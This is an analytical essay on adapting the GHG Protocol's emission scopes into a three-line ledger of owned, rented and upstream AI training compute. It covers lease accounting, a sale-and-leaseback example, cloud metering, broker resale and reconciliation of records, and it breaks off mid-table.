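# Emission Scopes 1, 2 and 3 as a Model for Counting Owned, Rented and Upstream AI Compute

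## The three emission scopes and their possible counterparts in compute

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol) is the most widely used set of standards for company emissions accounts. Companies that follow it sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from the extraction of its raw materials to the disposal of its products.

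AI regulators face a similar accounting problem. Some AI laws impose duties on developers based on how much computation, or compute, went into training a model. A developer can run that computation on its own machines or rent a cloud provider's. It can also benefit from earlier computation by training its model on the outputs of an existing one. A ledger modelled on the three emission scopes would count owned, rented and upstream compute separately. Whether the emissions rules support such a ledger depends on their details, some of which are under revision.

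### Origin, uptake and revision of the GHG Protocol

Two organisations convene the GHG Protocol: the World Resources Institute (WRI), a US environmental non-profit, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), a Geneva-based coalition of international companies. They launched it in 1998 and in September 2001 published the first edition of GHG Protocol's *A Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard*, or the Corporate Standard for short. The revised edition of 2004 is still current. It left most of the first edition alone but changed Scope 2 in a way that bears on compute. Under the 2001 definition, Scope 2 took in electricity that a company bought only to sell on, so a utility and its customer could both enter the same emissions there. Since 2004 a utility has put the power it resells to end users in Scope 3. (Cloud compute has resellers too, so a compute ledger would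 need some rule of this kind.)

The GHG Protocol partners added the *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard* in 2011, which divides Scope 3 into fifteen categories. They added the Scope 2 Guidance, which covers purchased energy, in 2015.

The GHG Protocol began as a voluntary scheme, but a good deal of regulation now relies on it. Its *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) describes how widely it is used. More than 10,000 companies have emissions targets validated by the Science Based Targets initiative, and each must first complete an inventory under the GHG Protocol's standards. Companies that report under IFRS S2, the climate standard of the International Sustainability Standards Board, must measure their emissions according to the Corporate Standard, and over 40 jurisdictions are adopting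 IFRS S2 or have proposed to. EU reporting rules require companies to consider the GHG Protocol's requirements. California is developing a programme that will require companies to disclose all three scopes.

The standards are being revised. In September 2025 the GHG Protocol announced a partnership with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has its own company-level standard, ISO 14064-1. Three months later GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) set out draft changes to the 2004 text. The largest would make Scope 3, so far optional under the Corporate Standard, compulsory. Another would let companies leave out no more than 1% of their Scope 1 emissions and 1% of their Scope 2 emissions. These changes are provisional, and the document's timetable has already lapsed. In July 2026 GHG Protocol (2026) announced that the Corporate Standard, the Scope 2 Guidance,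 the Scope 3 Standard and ISO 14064-1 will merge into one joint standard. A draft is planned for public consultation in the second quarter of 2027, with publication in the fourth quarter of 2028.

Scope 2 is probably the least settled of the three scopes. GHG Protocol (2026) received nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries to its consultation on purchased energy, and they diverged enough that it is now exploring several reporting approaches side by side. Anyone who adapts Scope 2 for compute is therefore working from a rule that GHG Protocol is still rewriting.

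### One tonne of carbon dioxide in three accounts

Three companies can each report the same tonne of carbon dioxide in a different scope. Suppose a power station burns gas and releases one tonne while generating electricity for a factory. The power company reports the tonne in Scope 1, because it owns the station. The factory reports it in Scope 2, because it bought and used the electricity. A retailer that buys everything the factory made with that electricity reports it in Scope 3, because under the GHG Protocol's 2011 standard, companies count all the upstream emissions of the products they buy.

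GHG Protocol works through a longer chain with numbers. A generator produces 100 megawatt-hours of electricity and releases 20 tonnes, or 0.2 tonnes per megawatt-hour. A trader buys all of it and sells it to a utility. The utility loses 5 megawatt-hours in its own wires and delivers the other 95 to an end user. The entries are then as follows:

| Company | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
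| Generator | 20 t | – | – |
| Trader | – | – | – (may mention 20 t outside the scopes) |
| Utility | – | 1 t (lost in its wires) | 19 t (resold) |
| End user | – | 19 t (consumed) | 1 t (optional, for losses in the wires) |

The Scope 1 column adds up to 20 tonnes, and so does the Scope 2 column. WRI and WBCSD defined these scopes so that no two companies would count the same emission in the same scope, provided that all companies draw their boundaries in the same way. A regulator could therefore add up either Scope 1 or Scope 2 across an economy and get a meaningful total, but could not meaningfully add the two together. Two companies may count the same emission in Scope 3, and GHG Protocol warns against adding up Scope 3 across companies.

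The scopes never overlap within one company's account, but they are designed to overlap across companies, because a company controls its direct emissions and can often influence its indirect ones. In the GHG Protocol's illustration, four parties can each reduce the same emissions in a way the others cannot. The electricity generator can switch to a cleaner fuel, the owner of an electrical appliance can use it less wastefully, the manufacturer can design a more efficient one, and the shop can stock it.

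A case in the Corporate Standard shows how much a company's account can miss without Scope 3. DHL Express Nordic, a transport company, reported 7,265 tonnes in Scope 1, 52 tonnes in Scope 2 and 327,634 tonnes in Scope 3. It had outsourced most of its haulage to partner firms, so about 98% of its emissions came from other companies' lorries. Counting only Scopes 1 and 2 would have made a large freight business look as if it emitted very little. Similarly, a compute account that leaves out upstream use might make a developer look as if it used little compute when it had trained a small model on the outputs of a very large one.

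### Which operations belong to the company, and which scope they fall in

A company has to decide which operations are its own before it can sort their emissions into scopes. The GHG Protocol calls the first step setting the organizational boundary and the second setting the operational boundary.

The 2004 text offers three methods for setting the organizational boundary. Under equity share, a company counts each operation's emissions in proportion to its economic interest, so a company with a 30% stake counts 30% of the emissions. Under financial control, it generally counts 100% of the emissions from any operation whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit, and none from an operation in which it holds a stake without that control. Operational control is also all-or-nothing, but it depends on whether the company has full authority to introduce and carry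 out its own operating policies at the site.

The GHG Protocol gives the example of a parent company, X, that fully owns operations A and B and holds a 30% stake in operation C, which another company runs. Suppose each operation emits 100 tonnes a year from its own furnaces (an invented figure). X then has 230 tonnes of direct emissions by equity share and 200 by financial control. If X also reports Scope 3, the other 30 tonnes appear there as emissions from an investment. Switching from equity share to financial control therefore moves 30 tonnes from Scope 1 to Scope 3 by changing which emissions X counts as its own, while the furnaces emit the same amount.

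The GHG Protocol's draft revision would narrow this freedom by abolishing equity share, recommending financial control and keeping operational control as an alternative. Government programmes tend to use operational control, since the operator is usually the party that has to comply.

The line between owned and rented compute also depends on the test of control that a regulator picks, because some AI developers build data centres jointly with partners and some lease whole clusters that a landlord owns and maintains.

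### Basic terms of training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that AI chips use. This total is easy to confuse with the speed that chip makers quote, which is in operations per second.

There are two common ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. The other starts from the model. A standard rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 13 trillion tokens, also needs about 3 × 10^25 operations. The two methods need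 different records, which helps with a three-line ledger because a developer that rents its chips can estimate its compute from its parameter and token counts, without seeing the provider's logs.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute that triggers duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. A compute cap is an amount that a developer may not exceed. Counting errors are more serious under a cap, because a developer that exceeds it has broken the rule rather than just taken on more duties.

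The remaining terms concern models that learn from other models. A teacher is a model whose outputs a developer uses to train another model, the student. Distillation means training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible output. Synthetic data is training data that a model generated, rather than data collected from people or the world. In either case, somebody has already used operations to train the teacher and run it before the student's training begins.

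### A three-line ledger for compute

No published proposal appears to apply all three scopes to training compute. The mapping below therefore applies emissions rules to compute by analogy. It is not part of the GHG Protocol, which covers only greenhouse gases.

| Emissions | Counterpart | What the line would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1: sources the company owns or controls | Direct compute (owned) | Operations on hardware that the developer owns or controls |
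| Scope 2: generation of purchased energy | Rented compute | Operations the developer buys from a provider that runs the hardware |
| Scope 3: all other value-chain emissions | Upstream compute | Operations already spent on the models or machine-made data that the new model learns from |

The power-station example carries over to compute quite neatly. When a cloud company runs an operation in its data centre, that operation is direct compute for the cloud company and rented compute for the developer that hired the machines. If another firm then distils the developer's model into a student model of its own, the same operation also becomes part of that firm's upstream compute.

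The fit is looser in other places. Scope 2 covers only electricity, steam, heating and cooling. A company that buys a cloud service would ordinarily report the associated emissions in Scope 3, under purchased services, so rented compute does not meet the definition of Scope 2, its counterpart in this mapping. The mapping also uses only the upstream half of Scope 3, which covers suppliers, and leaves out the downstream half, which includes the use of sold products. The downstream counterpart would be the operations performed when customers run a finished model, which are not training compute.

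A more basic mismatch is the unit of account. An emissions inventory usually covers one company over one year, while a training-compute threshold normally applies to one model, whose training may span two calendar years and whose teacher model may be older still. The GHG Protocol's separate Product Standard, also from 2011, covers the life-cycle emissions of a single product, so it is arguably a closer analogue for rules about single models. However, it tracks emissions by life-cycle stage, whereas the scopes are attractive for compute because they record who ran what.

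A hypothetical example shows how a developer's legal position can depend on which compute is counted. A developer spends 6 × 10^24 operations on its own cluster and 5 × 10^24 on rented machines, and trains its model on the outputs of a teacher model on which another company spent 2 × 10^25. The law sets a threshold at 10^25 and a cap at 3 × 10^25. If only direct compute counts, the developer is below both. If rented compute also counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the threshold applies. If upstream compute counts as well, the total is 3.1 × 10^25 and the developer has broken the cap, although another company ran most of those operations, possibly before the developer's model was planned.

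The GHG Protocol describes its standards as policy-neutral and expects regulators and target-setting programmes to decide which parts of a company's report matter for compliance. A compute ledger could work the same way. Developers would report owned, rented and upstream compute separately, and lawmakers would specify which of the three to add together for each threshold or cap.

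## Direct compute and the treatment of leased clusters

An emission belongs in a company's Scope 1 if the company owns or controls the equipment that releases it. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* lists four typical sources: fuel burned in fixed equipment such as boilers, fuel burned in vehicles, industrial processes, and leaks. For compute, the natural counterpart of the boiler is the chip that performs the operation. Direct compute would then be all the operations performed for a training run by chips the developer owns or controls, regardless of where the chips are housed or who pays for their electricity.

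Ownership and control usually coincide. When they don't, companies that use one of the two control approaches, rather than equity share, go by control. A company can have financial control of an operation through the power to direct its policies. Deloitte's *2.3 Control Approach* quotes the Corporate Standard as saying that a company also has financial control if it "retains the majority risks and rewards of ownership of the operation's assets". A developer might therefore have financial control of a cluster to which it never holds title, for example by promising to cover the owner's loss if the chips resell for little.

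### Leased assets under Appendix F

A lease separates ownership from use, so the Corporate Standard has special rules for leased assets in Appendix F, a later amendment. They rely on a distinction from financial accounting. A finance lease passes most of the risks and rewards of ownership to the lessee (the party that rents the asset), often because it runs for most of the asset's useful life. Under an operating lease, the lessor (the party that owns the asset) keeps them. Companies then report as follows:

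| Reporting company | Control approach | Finance lease | Operating lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessee | Financial | Scopes 1 and 2 | Scope 3 |
| Lessee | Operational | Scopes 1 and 2 | Scopes 1 and 2 |
| Lessor | Financial | Scope 3 | Scopes 1 and 2 |
| Lessor | Operational | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |

Scopes 1 and 2 appear together because both cover assets inside the company's boundary. Emissions from the fuel a leased lorry burns fall under Scope 1, and those from the purchased electricity a leased server uses fall under Scope 2. A compute ledger only needs to distinguish whether a leased cluster is inside the developer's boundary. If it is, operations on it would count as direct compute; otherwise, they would count as rented compute.

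On this reading, if two developers lease identical clusters on identical operating leases, the one using operational control would report all of the compute as direct, and the one using financial control would report none. If the lessee uses financial control and the lessor uses operational control, a cluster on an operating lease falls outside both companies' boundaries, so neither reports its operations as direct.

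Operating leases used to stay off the lessee's balance sheet, but US financial accounting rules from 2016 brought them onto it, as Bloomberg Tax's *Lease Accounting Rules Cost More Than Expected, US Review Finds* (2025) describes. The distinction behind Appendix F therefore no longer matches what a lessee's balance sheet shows.

### The dispute over leased assets in July 2026

The working group that is revising the Corporate Standard took up leased assets on 16 July 2026. The slides, GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Full TWG Meeting #7* (2026), set out three options from a task force of six volunteers:

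- Balance-sheet recognition: the party with the asset on its balance sheet reports the emissions in Scopes 1 and 2, and the other party reports them in Scope 3.

- Right of use: the party with the right to use the asset reports the emissions in Scopes 1 and 2, whatever its balance sheet shows, and the other party reports them in Scope 3.

- A different method for each control approach: companies using financial control follow the balance sheet, and companies using operational control follow the right of use.

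A lessee has a right of use if the contract gives it substantially all the economic benefits from using an identified asset and lets it direct how the asset is used. The lessee normally has to put such an asset on its balance sheet, so for lessees the first two options usually give the same result. They differ where accounting rules let companies leave leases off the balance sheet, which they can do for leases of up to 12 months and leases of low-value items such as office equipment. As GHG Protocol points out, a short lease can still involve a lot of emissions, for instance when a company hires generators for an off-grid site.

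The group was split. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #7* (2026) records an indicative poll of 42 members, in which 13 chose balance-sheet recognition, 9 chose right of use, 12 chose a different method for each approach and 8 abstained. Responses to a follow-up survey brought the totals to 14, 11 and 16 of 49, again with 8 abstentions, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #8* (2026). When members ranked the options on 4 August, right of use received 11 first places and the other two received 8 each. Twelve members ranked the different-methods option last, more than did so for either alternative. The numbers are small and the order changed with the format of the poll, so one can conclude little more than that no option had a majority. The task force was due to bring a final proposal to the group in the autumn.

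In an objection that bears directly on compute, a member worried that companies could lower their reported Scope 1 and 2 emissions by leasing assets instead of owning them, without changing the underlying emissions. The GHG Protocol's secretariat acknowledged this as a disadvantage of options that rely heavily on the balance sheet. Other members replied that the emissions would generally still appear in Scope 3, but several doubted that this was enough, because Scope 3 may receive less scrutiny.

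Balance-sheet recognition ties the emissions account to financial statements, which makes companies easier to compare, and a compute regulator might want to start from audited figures. Right of use, however, is closer to current practice and to the EU's simplified reporting standards, adopted in July 2026, under which the lessee reports the effects of using a leased asset as part of its own operations.

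Another member wanted the party that can reduce emissions to be accountable for them, and asked whether right of use would achieve this. The answer is unclear for emissions, since a tenant may be unable to replace the landlord's boiler. Right of use seems to suit compute better, because the comparable power is to start, change or stop a training run, and a developer with the right to direct a cluster's use has that power whether or not it owns the chips.

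### Four arrangements under the three options

The working group discussed only emissions. The following table applies its options to compute and shows where the developer would enter the operations. The fifth row covers a short lease, the case in which the options give different results.

| Arrangement | Balance-sheet recognition | Right of use | Different method for each approach |
|---|---|---|---|
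| Cluster that the developer owns, in its own building | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Developer's own chips in someone else's building | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Whole cluster leased for several years for the developer's sole use | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| The same cluster leased for 11 months | Rented | Direct | Rented under financial control, direct under operational control |
| Instances rented by the hour | Rented | Rented | Rented |

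The first row is simple. In the second, the developer owns the chips and leases only floor space, power and cooling. A similar arrangement has caused confusion in real estate. Landry's *Realigning Scope classification for landlord-controlled tenant space emissions* explains that GRESB, which runs a sustainability benchmark for real estate, had been treating emissions from tenant space as Scope 3 even where the landlord controlled them. GRESB is correcting this from 2026, because the GHG Protocol classifies emissions by operational control rather than location. In a shared data centre, the landlord might therefore be responsible for emissions from the cooling plant and the tenant for those from the servers. Counting compute avoids this split because the cooling plant performs no training operations.

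The third row depends on the contract. If the contract identifies particular machines, reserves them for the developer and lets the developer decide what they run, the developer has a right of use. This can be true even if the provider's staff maintain the hardware. If the provider can move the work to other machines whenever that suits it, accountants would probably treat the contract as a service, and the operations would count as rented compute under all three options. Even a five-year contract for a fixed quantity of cloud capacity may therefore belong in the last row.

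A developer that rents compute by the hour gets an instance, a virtual machine that the provider assigns to whatever hardware is free. The rental has no identified asset, so the developer gets no right of use, and the chips stay on the provider's balance sheet.

The options therefore agree on all four original arrangements and disagree only about short leases. For a lorry fleet this may be a minor flaw, because the operator needs lorries every year and would have to keep renewing its leases. Accountants also count any renewal that the lessee is reasonably certain to take up, so a chain of 11-month leases may not qualify for the exemption. But a 90-day training run fits within a single 11-month lease, after which the developer may not need the cluster again.

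A second weakness of balance-sheet recognition is that, read literally, it would have both parties to an operating lease report the same operations as direct. The lessee's balance sheet shows a right to use the cluster, and the lessor's shows the cluster itself. A compute regulator that adopted this option would need an extra rule to determine which entry counts.

### A sale-and-leaseback before a training run

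Suppose a developer owns the 10,000 chips from the earlier estimate of training compute and plans the same 90-day run, of about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. A month before the run, it sells the chips to an investment fund and leases them back. The chips stay in the same racks, and the same engineers run the same code on them. Assume that the deal counts as a genuine sale, which an option to buy the chips back would often prevent, and that any lease is an operating lease. The developer's direct compute for the run then depends on the accounting rule and the length of the lease:

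| Rule | No sale | 11-month leaseback | Three-year leaseback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix F, financial control | 3.1 × 10^25 | 0 | 0 |
| Appendix F, operational control | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Balance-sheet recognition | 3.1 × 10^25 | 0 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Right of use | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |

The option with a different method for each approach gives the balance-sheet result under financial control and the right-of-use result under operational control.

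Under a cap of 10^25 operations that applies only to direct compute, the developer would exceed the limit about threefold without the sale. If it sells the chips and leases them back for 11 months, it reports zero direct compute and complies, under either Appendix F with financial control or balance-sheet recognition. The fund would report the 3.1 × 10^25 operations as direct compute, since the chips are on its balance sheet. In an emissions account that entry would be useful, because the total across companies would stay the same. But a cap on training compute binds developers, and the fund is not training anything, so the entry would have no legal effect.

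Balance-sheet recognition would still improve on Appendix F under financial control, because it would catch the three-year leaseback. Right of use would catch both. A regulator could also apply the cap to direct and rented compute together. The developer would then report 3.1 × 10^25 operations in total under every rule, so it would gain nothing from the sale.

The revision of the Corporate Standard contains two further proposals that might help. The first concerns the base year, the past year with which a company compares its current emissions. Under draft text in GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Full TWG Meeting #8* (2026), a company whose emissions change scope because of outsourcing would reclassify its base-year emissions in the same way. GHG Protocol reports that in an August poll of 36 members, 19 wanted to require this and 11 to recommend it. A developer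 subject to such a rule could not present a leaseback as a cut in its direct compute, because it would have to move the base-year operations out of that category too. This would help with a limit on growth but not with a fixed cap, since the developer's current figure would still be zero.

The draft's second proposal recommends that companies using financial control separately report Scope 1 and 2 emissions from assets they operate but do not financially control, where this gives a fairer picture. GHG Protocol records that 29 of 49 members fully supported the wording and another 9 supported it with minor edits. A compute ledger could have a similar separate entry. The developer in the example would report zero direct compute and, next to it, 3.1 × 10^25 operations on hardware it ran but did not own. As in the emissions draft, this figure would remain outside the official total, but a regulator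 could still see it.

### Ownership and contracts of leading developers

How much the choice of rule matters depends on how developers get their chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

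OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. They rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. If direct compute meant only operations on chips the developer owns, both would report almost none, and a cap on direct compute would hardly affect them. Under a right-of-use test, much of their training could count as direct compute, depending on how many of their contracts reserve specific machines.

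Google and Meta have the reverse problem, because they own more compute than they use to train models. Google's fleet also serves its other products and its cloud customers, so its chip holdings overstate its direct training compute. Meta is a mixed case because it has signed deals to rent cloud compute on top of its own large fleet, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Recent contracts include several arrangements between full ownership and hourly rental. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to build its Hyperion data centre campus in Louisiana. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta agreed to lease the whole campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. The venture pays for the buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. If Meta buys servers and installs them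 there, it would own the chips but lease the building, and the servers' operations would be direct compute under all three options.

OpenAI's agreement with Amazon is harder to classify. The companies announced it in November 2025 as a seven-year, $38 billion commitment that gives OpenAI access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips in Amazon's data centres. The length and scale suggest a leased cluster, but the announced terms do not specify whether OpenAI has a right to particular machines or only to a quantity of capacity. If it has a right to particular machines, training on them would be direct compute under right of use. Otherwise, it would be rented compute.

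Anthropic may have both direct and rented compute on the same type of chip. In October 2025 it announced an expanded agreement with Google Cloud for up to one million TPUs, Google's AI chips, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic also planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Operations on the chips it buys would count as direct, while those on Google's cloud would count as rented unless the contract amounts to a lease.

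Ownership figures cannot show how much training falls into this middle ground, because a chip on Amazon's balance sheet may serve thousands of hourly customers or a single developer for years. The contracts could show this, and a company that follows current lease accounting rules already has to decide whether each large computing contract contains a lease. A regulator could therefore ask developers for that classification along with their operation counts.

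## Cloud compute and the rules for purchased energy

When a developer hires computing capacity without leasing particular machines, the operations it pays for run on hardware that another company controls. Electricity buyers are in a similar position. A factory that starts up its machines causes a power station to burn more gas, but does not control how the station burns it. The GHG Protocol gives purchased energy its own scope because electricity is among the largest sources of emissions for many companies, meters record how much they use, and they can cut the emissions by using less or changing supplier.

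Rented compute shares these features. It can make up nearly all of a developer's training compute, and the customer decides how much to use. The provider meters it, typically in chip-hours (one chip assigned to a customer for one hour). The Scope 2 rules are therefore worth trying on compute, even though the GHG Protocol puts cloud services outside Scope 2.

### Location-based and market-based accounts

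Companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways, both of which multiply the electricity a company consumed, in megawatt-hours, by an emission factor, in tonnes per megawatt-hour. The location-based method uses the average factor of the grid where the company consumes the power. The market-based method uses the factor of the power it has contracted for, which it usually documents with certificates from a wind or solar farm. Under the 2015 guidance, every company reports the location-based figure, and companies in markets with such contracts report both.

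Suppose a data centre uses 1 megawatt-hour every hour, or 24 a day, on a grid that emits an average of 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 9.6 tonnes a day. If it buys certificates for 24 megawatt-hours of solar power a day, its market-based emissions are zero. If it buys certificates for only 18, it counts the other 6 at the emission rate of the residual mix, the power that no other company has claimed. That mix is usually dirtier than the grid average because other buyers have already claimed much of the clean power. If the residual mix emits 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the data centre would report 3 tonnes a day.

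Once power enters a grid, nobody can tell which generator served which customer. Center for Resource Solutions' *Guidance for Participation in the GHG Protocol Scope 2 Update Public Consultation* (2025) defends the market-based method because contracts and certificates are the accepted way to pass on the attributes of generation where physical delivery cannot be determined. GHG Protocol notes that companies have proposed similar methods for aviation fuel, steel and other goods, typically where buyers draw on a common pool and cannot trace a product to its origin. It does not currently allow such methods for calculating Scope 1 or Scope 3 emissions.

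This argument does not apply to compute. A cloud provider has to assign each job to particular machines, and it records who used what for billing. Because the provider can trace the operations, a compute ledger does not need contracts to determine whose they were.

The location-based method does have a useful counterpart for compute, in which chip-hours correspond to megawatt-hours and operations per chip-hour correspond to the emission factor. A provider that knows only its average operations per chip-hour could apply that average to every customer, much as the location-based method applies one grid average to every user. This would give the right total but could divide it wrongly among customers. Suppose two customers each use a million chip-hours on chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second. One customer's jobs sustain 50% of that speed and the other's 30%. They perform 1.8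 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^24 operations respectively, but the average would give each of them 1.4 × 10^24. The more efficient customer's count would be about 20% too low, which is a problem for a regulator mainly interested in the largest training runs.

### The proposal to match power by hour and place

The market-based method lets a company cover its night-time consumption with solar power generated during the day. A GHG Protocol draft, open for comment between October 2025 and January 2026, would have restricted this. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), large organisations would have had to match their certificates to their consumption hour by hour, and the clean power would have had to come from a source that could plausibly deliver it to the place of use. Smaller organisations could have continued to match annually. Companies without hourly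 data could have used standard load profiles, which assume a typical pattern of consumption. A legacy clause would have protected existing contracts.

The solar farm in the example might produce all 24 megawatt-hours in eight hours of daylight, while the data centre uses 1 megawatt-hour every hour, day and night. Hourly matching would count the 8 megawatt-hours used during daylight and leave 16 unmatched. At the residual factor, reported emissions would rise from zero to 8 tonnes a day, although neither the solar farm nor the data centre had changed anything.

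Of 909 respondents who answered on hourly matching, 70% gave it little or no support, according to OneStop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026), and only 12% of companies were in favour. Many argued that the market-based method is meant to record what companies buy and already does so, without needing a physical link between a power plant and its customer. Others feared that stricter rules would raise costs and discourage companies from buying clean power voluntarily. Uptime Institute's *Scope 2 Guidance update* (2025) called the hourly approach beyond the resources of most data centre operators and electricity suppliers, and criticised how little input operators had had. In the UK, the accounting regulator FRC heard similar worries about data and cost from stakeholders who generally supported the aims.

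Supporters replied that companies in a growing number of markets already match by the hour, and that the change would make accounts better reflect when and where companies use power. Some wanted to go further and recognise only power from newer projects, so that claims to clean electricity would correspond to real growth in supply. Tim Mohin, GHG Protocol's chief executive, told Trellis in *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* that a plurality of respondents want a more rigorous standard but differ on what it should be. This is consistent with the weak support for hourly matching, because respondents can want stricter rules and still reject that one.

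A compute regulator can avoid most of this dispute, because total training compute does not depend on when the chips ran. It would still want the provider to keep timestamps, which show whether two customers have claimed the same chip for the same hour. Location records might also help show whether two rentals could have served one training run, although developers can spread a run over several sites.

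Another part of the proposal, which received moderate support, seems more useful for compute. A company with neither a contract nor a residual-mix figure for its power would have to assume that the power came from fossil fuels. This default is deliberately high to give companies a reason to find better data. A compute regulator could similarly assume that a customer's chips ran at 60% of their top speed unless the customer showed otherwise. Few developers would be undercounted, and those with lower figures would want to document them.

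### Cloud services in the GHG Protocol

The GHG Protocol puts a customer's use of cloud computing in Scope 3, not Scope 2, because the provider buys and consumes the electricity and reports it in its own Scope 2. Google's method for dividing emissions among its customers, set out in *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (2024), follows this rule and places all the Google Cloud emissions relevant to serving a customer in that customer's Scope 3. Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* likewise describes its customer reports as a suitable source for Scope 3 inventories.

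The European Data Centre Association's *Scope Emissions White Paper* points out that the scope for a data centre's electricity can depend on the type of data centre and on who is reporting. A company that runs its own servers in its own building reports their electricity in Scope 2. It would normally do the same for servers it owns and operates in someone else's building. If it moves the same work to a public cloud, it reports the electricity in Scope 3.

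The GHG Protocol also has guidance for the information and communications technology sector, with a chapter on cloud and data centre services. It builds on the Product Standard, so it is meant for estimating the life-cycle emissions of a service and does not create a special Scope 2 entry for cloud customers. For public clouds, it suggests estimates such as the share of a data centre's servers dedicated to a service. Customers have struggled to apply this because the large providers have treated server counts as commercial secrets.

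Applying these rules literally would therefore put rented compute on the upstream line, next to the operations that another company used for a teacher model. This would make a poor ledger because it would mix compute that the provider meters and the customer directs with computation that may have finished years earlier for someone else's purposes. It would also lose the feature that makes Scope 2 attractive, which is that a regulator can add up all customers' entries and compare the sum with what suppliers report.

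A better argument for the Scope 2 comparison depends on what each account counts. In an emissions account, a cloud customer is two steps from the source, because it buys computing from a provider, which buys electricity from a power station that burns gas. In a compute account, the customer is only one step away, because the provider itself performs the operations the customer buys. A factory that buys electricity is also one step from the power station. Rented compute therefore has the same position in a compute account as purchased electricity has in an emissions account. Lawmakers who adopted the three-line ledger could cite this reasoning, but they could not say that the GHG Protocol classifies cloud use this way.

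### Idle reservations and resold capacity

Developers often reserve capacity in advance and then leave some of it idle. Suppose a customer reserves 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second. It trains for 20 days at 40% utilisation (40% of the chips' top speed) and then stops. Counting by use gives 6.9 × 10^24 operations. Counting by contract, assuming 40% utilisation for all 30 days, gives 1.04 × 10^25. The customer would therefore exceed a threshold of 10^25 only if its compute were counted by contract.

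Both Scope 2 methods support counting by use. Even the market-based method starts from the power a company consumed and uses the contract only to choose the emission factor. A company that buys certificates for 24 megawatt-hours but consumes 18 accounts for 18.

Counting by contract can also inflate the total. If the provider let another customer use the idle chips for the last ten days at the same utilisation, they would perform a further 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The two contracts would then add up to 1.38 × 10^25 operations, although the chips performed only 1.04 × 10^25.

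Emissions accounts have a reason to count reservations, because an idle server still draws power that the provider has to assign to somebody. *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* allocates the energy of shared machines partly by the resources customers have reserved. An idle chip performs no training operations, so a compute ledger has nothing to assign, but a reservation contract is still useful as an early warning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), proposes that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to a training run, before it starts. At that point only planned or contracted figures exist.

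Brokers raise a different problem, because the compute they resell can be counted twice. The resale rule for electricity largely solves this by moving resold power to Scope 3, Category 3, according to Deloitte's *5.6 Process for Calculating GHG Emissions*. Suppose a cloud provider sells 10^25 operations to a broker, which uses 10^24 to train its own model and sells the other 9 × 10^24 to a developer. If the broker and the developer both entered everything they bought as rented compute, the entries would total 1.9 × 10^25. Under a similar resale rule for compute, the broker would enter 10^24 and the developer 9 × 10^24, giving the correct total of 10^25.

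The electricity rule does not require traders that sell to other intermediaries to report the emissions from that electricity. For compute, a regulator should probably require every intermediary to report what it resold and to whom. When compute is sold through a broker, the provider knows only the broker, and without the broker's records nobody could link the operations to the company that used them to train a model.

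### Matching providers' records with customers' records

The sums that make Scope 2 useful would allow a regulator to check rented compute from both sides. The reconciliation has three steps:

1. For each provider, add up the operations that ran on its hardware. The total must equal the provider's own use plus everything it sold.

2. For each customer, add up purchases from all providers and brokers, then subtract whatever the customer resold. The result is its rented compute.

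3. Across the market, compare the two sides. All sales, with resale taken out, must equal all customers' rentals.

The operations on all reporting providers' hardware therefore equal the providers' own use plus all rented compute. Each provider has to separate its own use from the operations it sells, because both run on chips it owns. A cluster under a long lease should be included in this check even if the lease test places it on the developer's direct line, since the provider will still have a record of it.

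Take a provider with 10,000 chips that have a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% utilisation for 30 days. Thirty days contain 2.592 million seconds, so the chips perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.592 million operations, or about 1.04 × 10^25. The provider trains nothing itself and sells 60% of the capacity to customer A and 40% to customer B:

| Entry | Chip-hours | Operations |
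|---|---|---|
| Provider: total on its hardware | 7.20 million | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Provider: own use | 0 | 0 |
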